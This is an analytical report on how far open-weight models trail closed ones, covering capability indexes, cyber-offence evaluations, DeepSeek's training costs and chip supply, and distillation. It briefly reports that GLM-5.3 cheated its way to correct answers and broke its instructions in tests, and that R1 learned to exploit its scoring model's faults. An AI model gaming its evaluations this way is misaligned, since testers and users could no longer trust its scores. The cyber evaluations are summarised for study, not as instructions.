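*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days major open releases since May 2024 trailed closed models at release. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. At their own releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek R1 was 130. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, started 175 days behind.

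A lag is different from the distance to today's best model. If F(t) is the best closed score on day t, and an open model scores s, then

lag = t − (the first day on which F was at least s)

distance = F(t) − s

The lag is the horizontal gap between the open and closed lines on a chart with time along the bottom, and the distance is the vertical gap. By 3 December, the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best closed score that day, 368, so the distance was 31 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Ergo, a difference of only 14 points. Closed models had started improving faster, so a three-month lag had come to mean a bigger difference in score.

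A lag of 93 days also does not mean that an open model will match Fable 5.2 in 93 days. Nobody will know the lag for that level of ability until an open model scores 368.

### General ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to estimate that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline rounded the average to three months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. The gap varied a lot over the period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and stayed level with the frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

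In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January at four months and the gap at 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. This is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier study's interval and the two studies averaged the lag differently, the earlier one over levels of ability and the later one over days.

The definition of "caught up" matters more than the difference between the two studies. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the data. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open model's measured score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6,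 above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. But its true score could plausibly have been anything from 148 to 159, so under the 5% rule it could also count as level with newer models. Epoch AI compares the average gap of 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months. The four-month estimate is therefore fairly generous to open models.

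CAISI also arrived at six months. It judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. Models that took different tests can be compared this way, as long as the tests overlap enough. On CAISI's charts, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it ten times out of eleven.

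Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which makes the case for open models, estimates that they trail closed models by about 4.4 months. Mozilla fitted a curve to data from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla also found that this task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. At any given moment, then, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

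Mozilla's doubling time for open models was shorter, at 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. A similar forecast has already failed. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December. The lag on that day, as Raschka measured it on a related index from the same company, was three months.

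Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, had not believed the line either. Repeating the exercise on 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, Dborin found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index and had grown moderately on most of the others.

### Hacking

Governments have concentrated on cyber capabilities because new ones are dangerous soon after they spread. In July 2026, AISI compared open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first was 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight required at least a decade of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2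 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from first entry to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

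AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, so the gap had probably narrowed. AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few such simulations. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

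The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, or 45 times less. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are calculated from the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

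AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together later that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was the best open model so far but a long way behind the leaders. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 reached the top milestone on none of the 41 flaws, while the leaders reached it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness.

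In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. But it did complete the whole attack in one run out of ten, while two of the closed models did so in six and seven. If each run has a one-in-ten chance, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike the simulation, real companies have defenders, who may notice the failed attempts.

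These results measure how far Kimi K3 trailed in capability, which sounds worse than how far it trailed in time. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be about level at hacking with Opus 4.6, from February. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but fell short of the 41% that GPT-5.5, from April, had scored on ExploitBench in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. By this rough estimate, Kimi K3 was between three and a little over five months behind when Moonshot announced it in July. Closed models had improved so much in the spring that a few months made the difference between no complete exploits and 20.

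The next strong open model was GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures from August, in which the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. It beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that test but trailed both on ExploitBench. The cyber version of Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit-building, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on this index and was level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

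Earlier in the year, Lyptus Research, a group of AI safety researchers, used 291 hacking tasks and found a similar lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

### Why the figures disagree

| Source | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
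| CAISI, July 2026 | 15 general benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

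Some of the variation comes from timing, because a measurement made on the day of a strong open release will give a shorter lag than one made a month later. Most of the rest comes from what the tests contain. On some indexes, open models have nearly caught up at coding, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Even within hacking, GLM-5.3 was ahead of two leading closed models at one skill and behind them at another. Lags tend to be longer on specialised tests than on general ones, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking.

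*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models, because every benchmark is the product of a particular era. The best open-weight and closed models all score near 100% on old tests, which hides any difference between them. In CAISI's mathematics results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of advanced high school problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. Scores this close to the maximum don't show that the two models are equally good at mathematics.

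Developers can also raise a model's scores on public tests by training it on similar problems or even, by accident, on the answers. In CAISI's private software test, PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language and CAISI runs hidden checks on the result. GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the checks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 61%, GPT-5.5 passed 78% and Mythos Preview passed 80%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and the other three scored between 81% and 90%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

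PortBench may just be harder, so tuning is not the only possible explanation for the wider gap. But Epoch AI says other evidence also suggests that open models do worse than closed ones on private tests, and that its four-month figure may therefore be too low. Models can also get a score without the ability by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations.

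Other problems make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not look for the prompts and settings that suit each open model best, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, which only told the model how to format its answer. The amount of text that testers let a model write can matter far more. Lyptus Research found that with a limit of two million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours. With ten million, it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. The task length that the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so raising the limit made as much difference as about ten months of progress, nearly twice the lag between open and closed models.

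GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, and a bigger budget would probably help both open and closed models. But AISI gave all models the same number of tokens, while attackers have to consider what those tokens cost. One full run of Opus 4.5 at the network attack costs as much as about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra runs would help with steps that the model sometimes gets right, but not with steps it can never manage.

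The largest unknown is how good the unreleased closed models are. Both Epoch AI and Raschka measure the lag behind publicly released models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the lag behind the true frontier is three months longer than the published figure. Companies may hold a model back for safety or commercial reasons, or to keep competitors from learning about it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi accepts a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 only if one excludes the Mythos class, counts from public release dates, and ignores GLM-5.2's missing features and weaker performance on unfamiliar problems.

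Some of these biases overstate the lag and others understate it, and nobody has measured them all for the same models. A lag of four to seven months behind the public frontier fits most of the 2026 results. The lag behind the companies' best internal models is longer, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

### What a few months are worth

People who think control is slipping away stress how short the lag is. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that in April 2026 Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The paper, which Anthropic researchers wrote about five months later, says GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, but Epoch AI's cyber index gives a broadly similar picture. Nathan Lambert, an AI expert,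 called GLM-5.3 "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities" in a post quoted by traeai.

Others stress that the lag has lasted. Open models matched closed models on Epoch AI's index for a while in 2024, but they have trailed in every 2026 measurement of general ability. AISI calls the lag preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before everyone has something similar. Anthropic tried to use it this way by giving Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On a smaller scale, Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before the full release.

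Finding a vulnerability does not protect anybody until users install the fix. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported an experiment on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the code to find the vulnerability. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

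This was a controlled test, but it shows that in some cases defenders have much less time than the lag between models. Once an open model can build attacks from published fixes, attackers can try to exploit each newly fixed flaw before users install the update. A head start of several months could still help if software companies use it to deliver their updates faster.

Many organisations cannot move that quickly. Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more optimistic about open models and says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Both can be right, because Hugging Face had skilled engineers who could use GLM-5.2 during the OpenAI breach, and most hospitals have no such staff.

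The lag also means that, for several months at a time, only a handful of companies, and the customers and governments they choose or are forced to serve, have the most capable models. The same lag leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. At the rate Mozilla measured, with task lengths doubling every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means that open models can handle tasks a little over half as long as closed ones can. If closed models began doubling every two months and the lag stayed the same, open models could handle only tasks less than a quarter as long.

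## DeepSeek's releases and the price of catching up

The argument that control is lost depends on open models following the frontier cheaply as well as closely. If catching up takes a billion dollars' worth of chips, governments can identify the few organisations able to do it. People who think catching up is cheap usually point to DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the US restricted their export, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023.

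### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek's V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI companies in 2024. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, called the price war an accident in an interview that MR Online translated. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, the reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. It updated V3 in March and R1 in May, released V3.2 late that year, and published two V4 models on 24 April 2026. A cheaper model, V4.1-Flash, followed in September.

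DeepSeek gave the sizes of its main models in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The usual rule, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, gives each model's training compute.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
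| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, and reported that V3 outperformed every other open model.

### The crash of 27 January 2025

On the benchmarks DeepSeek published, R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors had heard that DeepSeek trained its model for under $6 million, and they wondered why American companies were buying so many chips. TechSpot asked what would stop everyone else from doing what DeepSeek had done.

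That question matters for control as well as for share prices, because a government can hardly supervise every frontier developer if anyone with $6 million can become one.

Investors soon regained their enthusiasm for AI spending, as Cloutier and colleagues note, but the $6 million figure is still cited. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), an academic comparison of the GPT and DeepSeek models, compares it with a cost of about $100 million for GPT-4o.

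### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and reported the hours for each stage:

2,664,000 (main training) + 119,000 (lengthening the context) + 5,000 (post-training) = 2,788,000 GPU-hours

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it was never billed this amount. The company also said that the sum excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component to see how much it matters.

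DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are consistent with the computation V3 needed, although some people suspected the company of hiding much of its computing. Epoch AI calculated that 2,048 H800s running at full speed for the 55 days of main training could have done just over four times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) that V3 required. The chips therefore ran at about 23% of their maximum speed, which is rather low, so if anything the run was expensive for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar total using general scaling formulas, which predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

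So DeepSeek reported the figure honestly, but it covers only the final training run. For most AI companies, experiments cost more than that run. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, three companies of very different sizes. V3's post-training seems to have cost almost nothing partly because DeepSeek taught V3 to reason using outputs from one of its R1-series models. The figure excludes the work of developing that model and the salaries of about 150 employees.

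The chips were a much larger expense. In an essay on DeepSeek excerpted by AI for Less Suffering, Amodei cites reports that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20) and guesses that they cost about $1 billion. At that average of $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million. Patel and colleagues also estimate that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips. They estimate that its servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate, and they are confident that it spent more than $500 million on the chips.

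TechSpot reported the $1.6 billion as the model's "true costs", which overstates them. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, which uses them for trading, and the chips will serve many models over several years. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimates either. But anyone starting from nothing would need closer to hundreds of millions of dollars than to $6 million to do what DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek's published cost for R1 caused similar confusion. An updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price. That figure covers only turning V3 into R1 and excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, but ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated it as confirmation of the company's efficiency claims.

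Before DeepSeek released those hours, Epoch AI had estimated that the first phase of R1's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would bring the total for V3 and R1 to about 4 × 10²⁴. The published hours suggest a total nearer 3.5 × 10²⁴, if the chips worked about as efficiently as before. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the 4 × 10²⁴ figure with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, ten times as much, but calls the o1 number a "speculative guesstimate". That estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent relatively little compute on the later training, neither of which OpenAI has confirmed.

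R1's low price also made it look cheaper to build than it was. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of this difference to OpenAI's large profit margins, and Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain customers. They add that Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1 and charged even less for it, with no effect on Nvidia's shares.

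### Where the savings came from

DeepSeek did make gains in efficiency. The largest came from running only part of the model for each token. In most of V3's layers, nearly all of the parameters belong to 257 small networks called experts. The same one processes every token. The software scores the other 256 on how well they suit the token and also uses the best eight. V3 therefore uses only 5.5% of its parameters for each token, and using all of them would have taken about 18 times as much compute.

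This design saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have to hold all the experts. It also creates a lot of network traffic, since the experts for each token are usually on different chips. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia had built the H800 with the computing power of an H100 but slower links between chips, which made training harder. Epoch AI roughly estimates that just sending the tokens to their experts, one of several such transfers, could have tied up the network for 11 of the 55 days. DeepSeek's engineers overcame much of this difficulty by sending data while the chips were calculating and by arranging for experts on nearby chips to work together more often.

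A further saving came from compressing the model's working memory. A model refers back to every earlier token in the conversation as it writes. To avoid repeating calculations, the software stores a set of numbers for each token, and in long conversations these fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a short summary instead and expands it when needed. Patel and colleagues say it cuts this memory by about 93.3%, so the same chip can hold roughly 15 times as much text. With a million tokens of context, the newer V4-Pro needs a tenth of the memory that V3.2 needed and 27% of the computation per token.

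R1's own contribution was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek gave V3 mathematics and programming problems and had it write 16 answers to each. A program compared each mathematical result with the known solution, or ran the code on test cases. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, the training software calculates

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

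and adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive *A* more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to write model solutions or grade the reasoning. Over 10,400 rounds of this, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. It also learned to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its work.

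The formula also shows why the method depends on an expensive starting model. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. A model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this training can help, and V3 could do so because DeepSeek had already trained it for 2.8 million GPU-hours. The method also works less well where no program can check the answer. For tasks like writing, DeepSeek used another model to score the answers, but only for the last 400 steps of training, because with more, R1 learned to exploit the scoring model's faults.

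Most of these ideas were already known in January 2025. DeepSeek had described its memory compression in 2024, and Patel and colleagues say leading US laboratories were already training with 8-bit numbers, another of V3's efficiency measures. They also expected that Western companies would almost immediately copy anything useful DeepSeek published.

### After R1

DeepSeek's later models stayed within several months of the frontier but did not overtake it. By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, V3 matched GPT-4o seven months after OpenAI released it, and the May 2025 update of R1 matched o1-preview after eight and a half months. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro's reasoning to be three to six months behind the best closed models, while AISI's hacking tests placed the model further behind. On public tests of agents, DeepSeek rated V4-Pro about level with two other Chinese open models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6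 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Both companies have since released stronger models. Cloutier and colleagues write, with some exaggeration, that nobody ever used R1 for economically valuable work.

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute to train as V3, a modest increase for 16 months. Its training compute was less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. DeepSeek's statements suggest that it was short of chips, though it may have preferred to economise. When it launched V4, it blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for limited access to the Pro version and for Pro's price, which was up to 12 times that of Flash, as Republic World's *China's DeepSeek To Make Permanent 75% Price Cut* reported. DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped large numbers of systems built on its new Ascend 950 chips in the second half of the year.

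In May, without waiting for the new chips, DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price by 75%, to at most 6 yuan ($0.83) per million tokens. By November the price had risen. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a biology paper from that month whose researchers used the model heavily, gives a list price of $3.96 per million output tokens at peak times and half that at other times. Charging more at peak times suggests that DeepSeek lacked capacity, although it may also have wanted a profit.

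DeepSeek now hopes to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, which can already run finished models. On 1 December, it published its software for running models on Huawei's chips and said its own operations had proved that they could do so to the highest standards (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Training has been harder. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's processors to train V4, but the South China Morning Post wrote that the leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. In June, a team led by Huawei announced that it had used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips for post-training, the shorter stage after the main training run, on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*).

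DeepSeek reportedly plans to do the main training of its next model on Huawei chips, starting as early as the end of 2026, and calls this its biggest gamble, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 更新强化编程与成本优势，昇腾预训练计划叠加中美政策限制* (2026). Huxiu says the hard part is keeping 10,000 or more chips communicating quickly and recovering when some fail, and that nobody will be able to judge the full results before 2028.

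### Other Chinese companies publish their weights

R1 may have contributed most to the spread of AI by influencing DeepSeek's competitors. After its success, several Chinese companies began to publish weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and named DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that China dominated open models.

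These companies used a lot of Nvidia hardware too. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 H800s for ERNIE 4.5 and 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning on MiniMax-M1, at a cost of $530,000. The reinforcement learning was again only the last stage of a longer process.

Now that more companies publish weights, one company can stop without ending the supply of new open models. But Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning back towards closed releases. Beijing can also intervene. Huxiu reports that China has put export controls on models with more than two trillion parameters, which affects Moonshot's plan to sell access to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud service. Huxiu expects the controls to do less direct harm to companies like DeepSeek that publish their weights under a permissive licence.

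### Did DeepSeek show that restrictions fail?

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has argued that open-source software and clever ways of packaging chips together let China shrug off US technology controls (Lim 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). When V4 appeared, analysts quoted in EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* said China's AI industry no longer relied on foreign chips. The same article also reported DeepSeek's warning that a lack of high-end hardware was limiting its service.

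Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in January 2025, describing V3 as "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. According to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*, his essay said costs normally fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that matches a model seven to ten months later should need about 31% to 45% of what the pioneer spent.

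DeepSeek seems to have done better than that. V3 surpassed Llama 3.1 405B five months later with one-eleventh of the compute, although Meta had chosen a simple design that uses every parameter for every token. If Epoch AI's guess about o1 is roughly right, R1 also beat the trend by a wide margin. Amodei had commercial reasons to play down the achievement, but his essay's main point is correct. DeepSeek was following models that other companies had already shown to be possible, and it needed thousands of advanced chips to do it.

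V3 was also a poor test of whether export controls work, because the US had let Nvidia sell China the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100, and only banned it later. Amodei, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, says DeepSeek's chips included some that were still legal, some shipped before a ban, and some that "seem very likely to have been smuggled". The evidence for smuggling is uncertain, but the legal purchases alone show that the early rules had large gaps. After the US closed some of those gaps, DeepSeek reported shortages in 2026, which are better evidence that the controls restrict what it can build and how many customers it can serve.

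None of this helps with control over use. Anyone can download R1 for free, whether DeepSeek spent $6 million or $1.6 billion developing it. DeepSeek also published its methods, so a company that already has 2,000 good chips and skilled engineers can skip some of the experiments that led to V3. Repeating V3's final run would probably cost such a company a few million dollars in computing and produce a model at the level of late 2024.

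To answer TechSpot's question, a lack of chips, skilled staff and years of experiments would stop most people from building a frontier model, but not a determined government or a large technology company. There are therefore more possible frontier developers than there seemed to be before R1, but still few enough to list. If DeepSeek's gamble on Huawei succeeds, Washington will lose much of its influence over one of them. Beijing would gain influence because DeepSeek would depend on Huawei, a Chinese chip designer, and on the few Chinese factories able to make Huawei's processors.

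## Distillation: copying a stronger model's abilities

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Even if a developer keeps a closed model's weights secure, others can copy some of its abilities by training on the answers it sells. US officials and companies say that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a huge scale to make up for their shortage of chips. If so, distillation helps explain how open models stay within a few months of the frontier with much less compute.

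### Two methods with the same name

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, whose method copies the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7%, Melbourne 2% and a fourth word 1%. The student learns from all of these numbers at once. If P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and Q(v) is the student's, the training software minimises

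loss = −Σ P(v) × log Q(v)

summed over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The small numbers are useful because they show which mistakes are nearly right. To make them count for more, Hinton and colleagues divided the models' raw scores by a "temperature" before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 would turn 90, 7, 2 and 1 into about 65, 18, 10 and 7.

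The other method uses only text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the software minimises

loss = −[log Q(y₁) + log Q(y₂) + … + log Q(yₙ)]

where each Q takes account of the prompt and the tokens before it. This is how developers train a model on any text. The student sees the word "Canberra" and nothing about Sydney. If the teacher answered the same prompt thousands of times, Sydney would turn up in about 7% of the answers, so on average the student would learn the same thing as before, but from far more text.

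Outsiders can distil a closed model only by training on the text it produces, because its developer does not show them the probabilities that the 2015 method needs, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explained in February 2026. A developer that distils its own model, or has permission to distil another's, can copy the probabilities or even the teacher's internal calculations, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The dispute over Chinese companies is almost entirely about training on text.

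### How a developer distils a closed model

The developer first chooses prompts that cover the skills it wants. A typical dataset has had about a million prompts, and choosing them is often the hardest part today, according to *How distillation is used today* by Nathan Lambert, who works at the Allen Institute for AI and helped build Olmo 3, an open model.

Next, the developer collects the teacher's answers. It particularly wants the chain of thought behind each answer, because a student model learns more from seeing the steps. Companies such as OpenAI hide this text or show only a summary, so distillers look for ways to make the model output it. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the chain of thought.

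The developer then filters the answers. It can compare mathematical results with known solutions, run the code, and discard duplicates and garbled text. It can also have a strong model check the answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists data cleaning as a separate use of American models, as well as grading, in which the American model scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

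The developer then fine-tunes the student on the surviving answers, but a model near the frontier needs much more work. Lambert describes the first fine-tuning as the start of a "long, strenuous process" in which the developer generates and filters more data and finishes with extensive reinforcement learning. It can also be hard to predict which teacher will help. Researchers have often found that one teacher's answers make a student worse, and that the best teacher is an unexpected, smaller model.

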